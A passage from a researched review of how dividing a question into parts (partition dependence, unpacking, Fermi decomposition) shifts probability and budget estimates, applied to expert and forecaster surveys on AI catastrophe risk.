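| Best-performing share in a stock index | 1 in 30 | 19.8% | 18.0% |
| Weather, with five of the seven days counting | 5 in 7 | 56.8% | 66.9% |
| Candidate gets a job | 1 in 10 | 59.9% | 47.5% |

In the weather question in the fourth row, the longer list gives an equal share of more than half, and people's answers went up instead of down. So the effect doesn't come from the longer wording making every event sound unlikely.

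Ding and Feldman call this a mostly successful replication, though the effects were generally weaker than in 2003. The difference for the stock index was too small to distinguish from chance, and the sports result passed one statistical test but failed another. Many people also ignored the wording. A third of those who saw the two-case version of the first question still answered close to one in seven, compared with 48% of those who saw the longer version.

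The job question is the closest to a real risk assessment because participants had some evidence to use, part of a letter recommending the candidate. The wording still changed the average by more than 12 percentage points.

Decision analysts often give an expert a list of cases that covers every possibility and ask for the probability of each. In five studies reported in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Robert Clemen and Fox found that the answers leaned towards giving every case the same probability, both for separate events and for ranges of a measured quantity.

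*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes such judgements as a mixture of the person's evidence and a starting belief that all cases are equally likely. A simple version is

judged probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × equal share

where w is the weight of the starting point. Suppose someone's evidence supports a 4% chance of an AI catastrophe, and w is 20%. If the list is just "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the equal share is 50%, and the person will say 80% × 4% + 20% × 50% = 13.2%. If the list has one catastrophe and four kinds of future without one, the equal share falls to 20% and the answer to 7.2%. If it has four kinds of catastrophe and one future without any, the catastrophes' equal shares add up to 80% and the total is 19.2%. These numbers are invented, but they show why small probabilities are so exposed. A person whose belief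 was 50% would give exactly 50% with the two-case list, because there would be nothing to distort.

An analyst could also use the formula to correct the answers, by asking the same person to use both the two-case list and the list with four harmless futures. The answers differ by 6 percentage points and the equal shares by 30, so w is 6/30, or 20%. Working backwards from either answer then gives the original 4%. This only works if the person doesn't remember the first answer when giving the second. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, found that people's answers stay anchored to other numbers in a survey even when the questionnaire is carefully designed, and also recommend using a model to correct the answers.

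*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which untrained people gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number, and their answers still depended on the list of cases.

### Why it happens

These results have several explanations, and more than one may be right. The best known is availability, the tendency to judge something more probable when examples come to mind easily. A missing branch of a fault tree brings no examples to mind, so people forget to count it. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this against two other explanations. One was ambiguity, since someone who doesn't see "ignition" on the list might reasonably file a bad spark plug under "other engine problems". The other was credibility, since people may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

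These explanations suggest different remedies. If the problem is availability, people should try to think of missing causes before they estimate the catch-all. If it is ambiguity, the list needs better definitions. Neither remedy would do much about a pull towards equal shares. Fox and Clemen concluded that availability, ambiguity and a wish to give the experimenter the expected answer could not fully explain their results. This is clearest with measured quantities, because a range such as "between 20 and 24 degrees" is not ambiguous and nobody forgets that the temperature could be higher.

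Another possible explanation is attention, since people may think longer about whatever has its own line. Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein tested this for choices, not probabilities, in *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*. They offered 299 people a donation to one of six charities, three for animals and three for the environment. When the menu listed the animal charities separately and grouped the environmental ones on a single line, 85% chose an animal charity. When it grouped the animal charities instead, 53% did. If attention were the reason, listing unpleasant options separately should make them less popular, because people would think longer about their faults. The researchers did not find this, but they did find that people took the layout as a sign of what others usually choose.

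Something similar could happen with risks, and it isn't always a mistake. If a safety institute's report gives AI-designed pathogens a chapter and mentions AI-run power grids in a footnote, a reader with no other information has some reason to think the pathogens are more dangerous. That inference is a mistake if the author chose the chapters for convenience. The telephone-number experiment shows that people's estimates can add up to too much even when the choice of question carries no information.

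### Expertise, money and markets

In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, people who knew more about a subject showed less partition dependence. Top experts in decision analysis still showed some, even though their expertise was in methods for eliciting probabilities, so knowing about such biases evidently doesn't prevent them.

This is not very encouraging for AI risk. A mechanic has seen hundreds of cars that wouldn't start, whereas nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. AI researchers know far more than the public about how the systems work, but that is only part of what they need to estimate the risk.

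Real money might make people more careful. Ulrich Sonnemann, Colin Camerer, Craig Fox and Thomas Langer tested this in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (2013). They studied prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays £1 and trades at 35p, the price implies a probability of about 35%.

In their laboratory experiment, 192 people traded contracts on finance, sport and the weather. The researchers divided the possible results into four ranges, then merged the lowest two for one group of traders and the highest two for another. The Journalist's Resource, a website that summarises research for reporters, gives the example of the temperature in Münster. The contract for 20 to 23.9 degrees traded at 0.354 and the contract for 24 degrees or more at 0.496, a total of 0.85. The merged contract, for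 20 degrees or more, traded at 0.707. The average gap between the total price of the split contracts and the price of the merged one was 0.149 for weather, 0.229 for sport and 0.267 for finance.

These gaps are large, but the experiment's design prevented arbitrage from narrowing them. Traders who saw the split contracts could not trade with those who saw the merged one. In a market that offered both, someone could have bought the merged contract for 0.707, sold the two split contracts for a total of 0.85 and kept the difference.

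The researchers also ran a game over several weeks in which 456 people bet on basketball and football. Again, when a range was split, the probabilities people gave its parts added up to more than the probability other people gave the whole range. The median difference was 0.20 for basketball and 0.15 for football.

Evidence from existing markets supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker because the researchers couldn't control the lists. In 153 markets where traders bet on economic statistics, prices predicted the statistics reasonably well but leaned towards giving every range the same probability. According to Caltech, where Camerer works, these traders included well-informed people at major financial institutions. In horse racing, gamblers tend to bet too much on horses that are unlikely to win. Data on 6.3 million starts showed that they overrated these horses more in races with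 fewer runners, as you would expect if they started from equal shares, which are 17% in a race with six horses and 8% in a race with twelve. Other explanations could account for any one of these four results, but the researchers argue that none accounts for all four.

A market on AI catastrophe would probably correct its prices less well than a market on the weather, because nobody could collect on a correct bet that humans will go extinct. The temperature in Münster is known by the end of the day, and traders who were wrong lose money and can learn from it.

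None of these experiments was about AI, so they can't show how many percentage points a particular list adds to someone's P(doom). They make it likely that the list affects the estimate, especially for people who know little and answer quickly. They are weaker evidence about someone like Carlsmith, who argued for each premise at length and compared his total with the totals from other versions. They also can't show which list is best. If a person says 13% with one list and 7% with another, at least one answer is wrong, and both may be wrong.

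### Dividing a budget between catastrophes

People who estimate risks often also have to divide money among those risks. Elga and colleagues worked out the best way to divide a budget among independent existential risks, then tested whether people divide it that way.

Let s be humanity's current chance of surviving a particular risk, and let a be the amount by which spending the whole budget on that risk would raise the chance. If the risk receives a share v of the budget, the chance of surviving it becomes s + a × v. Humanity has to survive every risk, so the goal is to maximize the product of these chances.

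What matters for each risk is the ratio s/a, which the researchers call complacency. A low ratio means that the danger is great, or that money does a lot to reduce it, or both. Here is an invented example with a budget of $100 million:

| Risk | Chance of survival now (s) | Increase from the whole budget (a) | Ratio (s/a) | Best share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40 points | 1.0 | $75 million |
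| B | 45% | 30 points | 1.5 | $25 million |
| C | 80% | 10 points | 8.0 | nothing |

Risk A has the lowest ratio, so it gets money first. Each $10 million spent on a risk raises its ratio by 0.1, so after $50 million A's ratio is 1.5, the same as B's. A and B then get $25 million each from the remaining $50 million. Risk C would get money only if the ratios of the other two reached 8. With this allocation, the overall chance of survival is 70% × 52.5% × 80% = 29%. Dividing the money equally among the three risks would give 24%, and spending nothing gives 14%.

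In the first experiment, 783 Americans played the director of an organisation that works to reduce existential risk. Each worked through six problems drawn from a set of 120. In each problem, they divided an imaginary $100 million among three disasters, with the goal of minimising the chance that any of the three happened. They knew the probability of each disaster and how much the money would reduce it.

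The participants spread the money too evenly. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is 0 if one risk gets everything and about 1.10 if all three get the same amount. The best allocations had an average entropy of 0.83, while the participants' had 1.03. Dividing the budget 68-22-10 gives an entropy of 0.83, and 50-30-20 gives 1.03. Averaging can exaggerate the evenness a little, because if half the participants put everything on A and half put everything on B, the average looks like an even split that nobody chose.

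People went wrong partly because they paid too little attention to how dangerous each risk already was, though they correctly gave more money to risks that money could reduce. The researchers fitted a simple formula with one weight for how strongly people respond to the chance of survival and another for how strongly they respond to the effect of money. Matching the best allocations required weights of 3.63 and 2.98, but the participants' weights were 0.97 and 2.39. They responded to the effect of money about four-fifths as strongly as they should have, and to the danger itself only about a quarter as strongly.

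The chances of surviving each risk multiply, so an extra percentage point is worth more where survival is less likely. If the goal were to add up the chances, the current danger wouldn't matter, and the whole budget should go wherever it buys the most percentage points. The participants weren't simply adding, since they didn't put everything on one risk.

In a second experiment, 797 people saw the same problems described in terms of avoiding disasters. Another 492 also saw the number by which the whole budget would multiply each chance of survival, which contains the information they needed. Neither version helped, and the allocations were much like those in the first experiment, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.90. The paper also reports that average allocations did not differ at all between the versions, but they could not have, because three shares of one budget always average a third.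 The multiplying numbers seem to have confused people, as 59% of the group that saw them failed an attention check, compared with about 34% of the others.

The participants were members of the public with no training and no real money at stake, and Elga and colleagues say someone should repeat the study with policymakers. In the problems, every dollar also did as much good as the one before. In reality, the first million spent on a neglected risk probably achieves more than the hundredth, which would make spreading the money more sensible than it was in the experiment.

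Every problem had three fixed risks, so the study did not test whether grouping the risks differently would change the budget. We can only infer that it would, though other experiments support this inference. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that grouping affected how people divided money among beneficiaries, but less so for people with relevant experience or strong preferences. Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition Dependence in Financial Aid Distribution to Income Categories*, note that people often spread resources across categories, even arbitrary ones.

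The results for choices are less consistent. In the 2003 experiments, 23% of people took a risky bet when the wording suggested two cases, compared with 11% when it suggested a longer list. Ding and Feldman found 21% and 24%, a small difference in the opposite direction that could easily be due to chance. But they paid everyone a fixed amount, whereas some people in the original study won real money. They also describe attempts to repeat an experiment in which people choose sweets from several bowls, which produced conflicting results.

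Suppose a foundation asks its staff to divide $90 million among "AI", "natural pandemics" and "engineered pandemics". If they split it evenly, AI gets $30 million. If the list is instead "AI misuse", "AI misalignment" and "pandemics", an even split gives AI $60 million. Staff would probably not split the money exactly evenly, but if they leaned even partly toward an even split, the choice of list would change AI's total by millions of dollars.

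Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on the total risk, instead of asking them to compare the risks one by one. This could also weaken the influence of grouping, because the foundation would compare one number per budget. The researchers did not test the idea, and someone would still have to estimate those numbers.

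## Tests of whether splitting a question improves the estimate

Dividing a question into parts changes people's estimates, but that doesn't show whether the new estimates are more accurate. To find out, researchers need questions whose answers they can look up or wait for.

Splitting could help because people often know more about the parts than about the whole. Few people could say how many rolls of film a country buys in a year, but many have some idea of its population and of how many families own a camera. Errors in different parts may also cancel out. But if the parts are all underestimated or all overestimated, the errors compound, as in the earlier example of six underestimated steps. The chosen parts may also be harder to estimate than the original question.

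### Estimating quantities by parts

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested whether splitting a question improves the estimate on 151 students at the Wharton School. In each class, about half the students estimated some quantities directly. The others answered a series of smaller questions, and the researchers combined their answers. For the question about Polaroid film, the smaller questions covered the US population, the average family size, the percentage of families with cameras, the percentage of those cameras that were Polaroids, the number of rolls each owner used, and the percentage of the film that was colour.

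The researchers measured accuracy by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. If the true value is 10, guesses of 2 and 50 both have an error ratio of 5, and a perfect guess has a ratio of 1. These are the median ratios for one group of 50 students:

| Quantity | True value | Direct estimate | Estimate by parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US families | 57 million | 1.3 | 1.3 |
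| High-school dropouts in a year | 2.69 million | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Rolls of Polaroid colour film | 51 million | 10.2 | 7.0 |
| Pounds of tobacco produced | 1.8 billion | 18.0 | 7.4 |
| Postcards sent to a radio contest | 66.5 million | 831.3 | 147.8 |

In 13 such comparisons across three groups, splitting did worse only once, by 6.0 to 5.9. It generally helped most on the questions the students knew least about, but the typical estimate for the postcards was still wrong by a factor of almost 150.

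The students did not choose the parts. In a follow-up, 11 students who made up their own parts did worse than 11 who were given them, though the difference could easily be due to chance. This matters for AI risk because assessors usually have to choose their own parts.

Later work was less favourable to splitting. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, reanalysed a 1988 study by MacGregor, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. For six problems with very large answers that people disagreed on, splitting cut the typical error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0. For five problems with smaller answers that people mostly agreed on, splitting raised the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3.

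They then ran a new experiment with 280 people and ten problems:

| Quantity | Direct estimate | Estimate by parts |
|---|---|---|
| *Answers in the millions or billions* | | |
| US car accidents in a year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made | 17.4 | 10.0 |
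| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| *Answers of about 4,000 or less* | | |
| Bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting the question improved the estimates for five of the six large quantities and worsened them for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain for the large quantities as roughly 20-fold, but they calculated it by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios instead gives a median improvement of about four-fold.

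Splitting worked badly on the question about Argentine immigrants because people were as uncertain about each part as about the whole, and their errors were not independent. The typical person got one part, the US population, wrong by a factor of almost two. In a real assessment, someone could look that number up.

Splitting the question prevented some very large errors, but it didn't produce more answers that were nearly right. Direct estimates were within 10% of the truth 10.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for estimates built from parts. Both groups of people were badly overconfident, since they had expected 38.9% and 32.6% of their answers, respectively, to be that close.

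MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that people should split a question only when the answer is very uncertain and extreme, and the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. How errors multiply helps explain this advice. Suppose an answer is the product of six parts, each off by a factor of 1.2. If the errors go up or down at random, the product will typically be off by a factor of about 1.6. If they all go the same way, it will be off by a factor of 3. Either result would be much better than a direct guess at the number of car accidents, but worse than a direct guess at the number of presidents.

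### When random errors cancel

The same trade-off applies to probabilities. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988) derives a formula for the random error in a probability built from parts and compares it with the error in a direct estimate. Random error is how much a person's answers would vary if they could answer the same question afresh many times.

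A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose the electricity company wants the probability that someone will use AI to attack its grid within five years. Its analyst could estimate this directly, with a typical error of 10 percentage points. Or the analyst could first ask whether relations with a hostile neighbouring country will get worse. This is a conditioning event, meaning an event that the analyst supposes to be true and then false. The analyst puts its probability at 50%, and the probability of an attack at 40% if relations get worse and 20% if they don't:

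50% × 40% + 50% × 20% = 30%

Suppose each of these three estimates also has a typical error of 10 points, and the errors are independent. The two conditional probabilities each count for half of the answer, so each contributes an error of 5 points. An error in the probability of the conditioning event matters only as far as the event changes the risk. Here it changes the risk by 20 points, so a 10-point error moves the answer by 2 points. Independent errors combine through their squares:

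√(5² + 5² + 2²) = 7.3 points

Splitting has reduced the typical error from 10 points to 7.3. But if the analyst makes the same error in both conditional probabilities, perhaps by being too worried about AI in general, the errors don't cancel. The typical error is then √(10² + 2²) = 10.2 points, slightly worse than the direct estimate.

The choice of event also matters. Suppose the analyst instead picks an event that nearly settles the question, gives it a probability of 25%, and puts the risk of an attack at 90% if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The estimated risk is still 30%, but the same independent 10-point errors now produce a total error of 11.2 points, because the estimate depends heavily on the probability of the event. If the analyst knows that probability to within 2 points, and each conditional probability to within 5, the total error falls to 4.3 points.

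Andradóttir and Bier (1998), in *An analysis of decomposition for subjective estimation in decision analysis*, studied when such informative events are better than less informative ones. When people can estimate the events' probabilities fairly precisely, the results resemble the rules for stratified sampling, in which a pollster divides the population into groups of similar people.

Adding conditioning events does not by itself tell an analyst more about the future. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (Andradóttir and Bier, 1997) points out that earlier analyses held the precision of the estimates constant as the number of events grew, which is unreasonable and in some cases mathematically impossible. Under that assumption, if the events are equally likely and the conditional probabilities have independent 10-point errors, those errors would contribute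 5 points of error to the total with four events, but only 1 point with 100. An analyst with 100 scenarios would probably know little about most of them and repeat the same mistakes in many.

When they let precision change with the number of events, they found some cases where splitting never helps, some where it always helps, and some where it helps only near the best number of events. So no single number of parts is right for every question. *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation* (Mosleh and Bier, 1992) gives examples where choosing poorly how far to split a question, or how to recombine the parts, makes the estimate significantly less accurate.

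Splitting a question made probability estimates more accurate in at least one test. Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, asked graduate business students 32 general-knowledge questions. Probabilities that the researchers calculated from the students' estimates of conditional parts were more accurate than the students' direct estimates, and changed less when the students answered the questionnaire again. But repeating or averaging estimates doesn't remove a bias that affects every part, such as the unpacking effect.

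### Forecasting real events

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock ran forecasting tournaments and called the best performers superforecasters. Many of them break questions into parts, a habit that Tetlock and Dan Gardner call "Fermitisation", after the physicist Enrico Fermi. Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) report in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* that Tetlock and Gardner consider this habit a key to the superforecasters' success. That is some evidence that splitting helps, but superforecasters have other good habits too, so their success doesn't show how much splitting contributes.

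Gomez and colleagues ran an experiment with 96 people in April 2019. Participants forecast whether Theresa May would call an election within 30 days, whether Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a marijuana-based drink in that time, and whether Rafael Nadal would play in a hard-court competition in that time. They first estimated each probability directly, then estimated how likely success would have to be for the person to act and how likely success actually was.

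The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

They tried four rules for combining the parts. Suppose a participant thinks May would call an election only if she had at least a 50% chance of winning, and that her chance is 80%. One rule treats her as perfectly rational and gives a 100% probability that she calls it. The other three allow for uncertainty or mistakes; one would give 62% and another 57%. The first rule scored worse than the direct forecasts, and the other three scored better.

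Part of that improvement may come from avoiding extreme probabilities. The rule that gives 57% never produces a probability below 27% or above 73%, which protects poor forecasters from large penalties. Gomez and colleagues found that combining the parts tended to help the worst forecasters and harm the best. For every rule, about half the scores were still worse than 0.25. With only three events, a rule could also do well by luck.

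Thinking about the parts may also help people who ignore the formulas. When participants gave their direct forecasts again at the end, about 30% of the forecasts changed, and those improved by an average of 0.05.

### Language models told to split questions

Language models make it possible to test many ways of splitting on the same questions. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave models 100 questions about events in December 2024, after their training data ended. A control prompt simply asked for a probability, and other prompts added an instruction. The table shows how much some of these instructions changed the Brier score, which averaged about 0.21 to 0.23 depending on the model:

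| Instruction | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Start from how often similar events happen | −0.011 |
| Time decomposition | −0.008 |
| Event decomposition | +0.007 |
| Fermi estimate | +0.008 |
| Conditional odds | +0.023 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

In the main analysis, only the Bayesian instruction and the conditional-odds prompt had effects too large to put down to chance, and both made the forecasts worse. The Bayesian instruction told the model to start with a probability and update it on specific information. The conditional-odds prompt, written by superforecasters, asked the model for two or three related statements and for the odds of the event if each were true.

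The conditional-odds prompt doesn't ask how likely the related statements are, or how likely the event is if they are false, so the model doesn't produce all the probabilities it needs to calculate the answer. Forecasts made with this prompt averaged 50%, whereas each model's average over all the prompts in that study was between 41% and 45%. The models, such as GPT-4o and o1, are long out of date, and newer ones might follow such instructions better.

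A more recent test found a benefit. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write three to five smaller questions for each of 500 questions about late 2025. GPT-5 researched and forecast the smaller questions, and Gemini 3 Pro made the final forecast after seeing this work. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.132 with the smaller questions and 0.141 without them. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions, the forecasts made with smaller questions scored better in 94.4% of the samples.

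But that version also had more research available, some of it from two days later. A fairer control would have put the same effort into more research on the original question. Gemini also didn't have to multiply the smaller forecasts, since it could use them in any way.

Letting a language model choose a probability itself may work better than calculating it from separate estimates. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system in which a model revises a probability and a written summary of the evidence after each search. The researchers also had the model estimate how strongly each piece of evidence supported the event, then calculated the probability with Bayes' rule. This was less accurate than letting the model choose the new probability itself. Bayes' rule is correct, so the problem was probably in the numbers used in the calculation.

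Splitting a question can make errors easier to trace, apart from any effect on accuracy. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a system that starts with a base probability and adjusts the odds for each relevant factor. For example, a base probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. A factor that triples those odds makes them 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. Once the outcome is known, someone can see which adjustment was wrong.

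Such a record is less useful if the model picked the wrong factors. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict on which smaller questions their own forecasts would differ. It compared these predictions with the actual differences across many forecasts of 59 basketball games and 15 other events. The two matched less often than they would have with randomly shuffled labels. For example, a model expected its forecasts of whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt to depend on the airline's cash, but one thing they differed on was how much a rival's recent bankruptcy mattered.

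This doesn't prove that the models had chosen bad parts. Cash could be crucial to the airline's survival even if the same assumption about it went into every forecast. Reber and colleagues also mention CruxBench, which measures how much a prediction market moves once the answer to a question the model chose is known. The best model scored 0.016 bits, slightly above the 0.007 for a baseline that picked the time at random.

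### How far the results apply to AI catastrophe

In all of these tests, researchers could check the answers, usually in a reference book or within a few months. If someone split a question badly, the error showed up in their score. Nobody can score an estimate of AI catastrophe this way, so an assessor could keep using the same bad split for decades.

The largest gains also came from quantities in the millions or billions, which people find hard to picture. MacGregor and Armstrong expected similar trouble with tiny probabilities, such as the chance of dying of botulism next year, which they put at 1 in 100 million. But none of their ten problems involved a tiny probability, and a 5% or 50% chance of AI catastrophe is not nearly that small.

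The forecasting tests did use probabilities, but Brier scores are a poor measure of accuracy on rare events. If an event has a 1% chance, a forecaster who says 5% is wrong by a factor of five, yet scores only 0.0016 worse on average than one who says 1%. That difference is less than a fifth of the improvement that Bosse and colleagues found with 500 questions.

The advice most likely to carry over to AI risk is to split a question only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. Some parts of the AI question may be easier. For instance, an assessor can use trends in test scores to estimate when AI will be able to do certain tasks. But the difficulty of making powerful systems safe may be no easier to estimate than the risk of catastrophe.

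To test whether splitting a question improves the estimate, MacGregor and Armstrong suggest comparing how much people disagree about the parts, the recombined answer and the whole question. If people disagree less about the whole, the direct estimate is probably better. AI researchers could run the same check on a panel of experts, although experts who agree about a part may all be wrong about it.

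## Expert surveys that ask about AI risk whole and in parts

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the same people estimated the risk of human extinction both directly and in parts, so the two kinds of estimate can be compared. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. They worked in teams and tried to persuade one another. Because nobody could be rewarded after extinction for having predicted it, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts of distant events.

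A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The organisers asked for the total risk separately instead of adding up the causes. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, gives the superforecasters' median answers for 2100:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
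|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Causes humans have no part in | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| *Sum of the causes* | *7.98%* | *0.47%* |
| Total, as a separate question | 9.05% | 1% |

The listed causes make up 88% of the superforecasters' total estimated risk of catastrophe but only 47% of their total for extinction. Taken literally, these figures mean that the superforecasters thought unlisted causes were more likely than AI to end humanity.

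But medians can fail to add up even if every person's answers are coherent. Suppose three forecasters consider AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and ignore any overlap. Each gives 6% to a different cause and 1% to each of the other two, so each has a total of 8%. The median for every cause is 1%, so the medians add up to only 3%. The sum can also be too high. If each forecaster gives 0% to a different cause and 5% to each of the other two, the medians add up to 15%, although everyone's total is 10%. Averages don't have this problem, provided that the same people answer every question.

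This probably explains only part of the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pathogens. If the participants were in the same order on every question, the same person would be the median each time, and the medians would add up exactly. Some people may also have chosen 1% as a round number without adding anything up. The unpacking effect can't explain the gap, since it would make the parts add up to more than the whole. The researchers could settle this by subtracting each participant's estimates for the separate causes from that participant's total.

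The experts' medians are even harder to add. The median forecast of all experts was 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction. The median forecast of the AI experts, about 30 people, was 12% for catastrophe from AI and 3% for extinction from AI. The 6% and 3% come from different groups, so they don't show that experts attribute half of extinction risk to AI.

The AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Both groups answered the same questions, so the way the organisers divided the risk can't explain the difference. Four months of discussion barely changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially about distant events, where they were unlikely to be embarrassed by being proved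 wrong.

After the tournament, 78 superforecasters also estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Their median was 1%, compared with 0.225% in the tournament for extinction caused by AI. Hadshar describes this as more than quadrupling the risk. But the later question didn't name a cause of extinction. If people took it literally, the right comparison is with their estimate for extinction from any cause, and the median for that among all the superforecasters was already 1%.

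### Percentages and odds

The tournament's researchers also surveyed 912 college graduates. Answering in percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw some probabilities for comparison, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then gave their answers as "a 1-in-X chance". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

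These answers are lower by factors of 750,000 and 600,000. The effect is far larger than any in the experiments on partition dependence, but it comes from a change of format, since the events and the list of causes stayed the same. The follow-up changed both the scale and the examples, so we can't tell which mattered more. But AI's share of the total changed little. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people used percentages, and 50% when they used odds.

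So a survey of the public may give some information about which risks people consider larger but almost none about how large the risks are. One of the institute's staff expected the effect to be weaker among experts and superforecasters, but the researchers had not tested this.

### Tasks, occupations and extinction

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. The respondents, 15% of those contacted, had all recently published at one of six leading AI venues. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do so for every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

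If an occupation is just a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be the same or earlier. Yet in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, too, the date for occupations was more than 60 years later than the date for tasks.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. The people in the occupation group first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have brought obstacles to mind, much as spelling out the alternatives to an event makes the event seem less likely. But the questions differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of dividing a question. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and some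 people may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations.

The answer format mattered here as well. People put the 50% date for all tasks 17 years away when the researchers supplied probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years away when the researchers supplied years and asked for probabilities.

The survey also had three versions of a question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each person saw only one:

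| Cause of the outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The mean in the second row is slightly lower than in the first, which makes sense because adding a time limit makes the event narrower. The mean in the third row is higher than in the first, but it shouldn't be, because losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could lead to this outcome. The two means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the 2022 survey produced the same medians for these two questions. Naming a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have read "human inability to control" as something to assume.

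Nearly all respondents also answered a question in which they assumed that machines able to do every task would exist, and divided 100% among long-run outcomes ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9%, well below the mean answers of 14% to 19% from largely the same people when asked only about extinction or disempowerment.

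Partition dependence would produce this difference. The comparison is imperfect because someone could expect a less capable AI to cause extinction, or might not consider disempowerment extremely bad. The median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5%, so partition dependence may not have affected the typical respondent much. The difference in the means comes mostly from people who gave high numbers.

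### Choosing questions by how much they matter

The surveys described above used divisions that researchers chose in advance. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, instead looked for the questions whose answers would most change a forecast of AI-caused extinction by 2100. A conditional tree is a diagram that branches on whether an earlier event happens and gives the probability of extinction on each branch.

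The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and asked each to name events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would considerably change their estimate. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen.

From these numbers one can calculate the value of information, which depends on how much a forecaster expects the answer to change the forecast. Here is a simplified version. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 2%. A certain event has a 10% chance, and would raise the estimate to 11% if it happened and lower it to 1% if it didn't. The average change is

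10% × 9 points + 90% × 1 point = 1.8 points

Another event would raise the estimate to 50%, but has only a 0.1% chance of happening. The average change in the estimate is about 0.1 points, so this event is much less useful to ask about.

McCaslin and colleagues express the value of each question as a percentage of the maximum possible. Their best question, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and humanity would respond ineffectively, scored 6.34%. Another, about AI systems restricting many people's rights or access to essentials, for example by freezing their bank accounts, scored 3.55%. They compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions, the best of which scored 0.28%. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as the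 popular ones. For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could have been due to chance.

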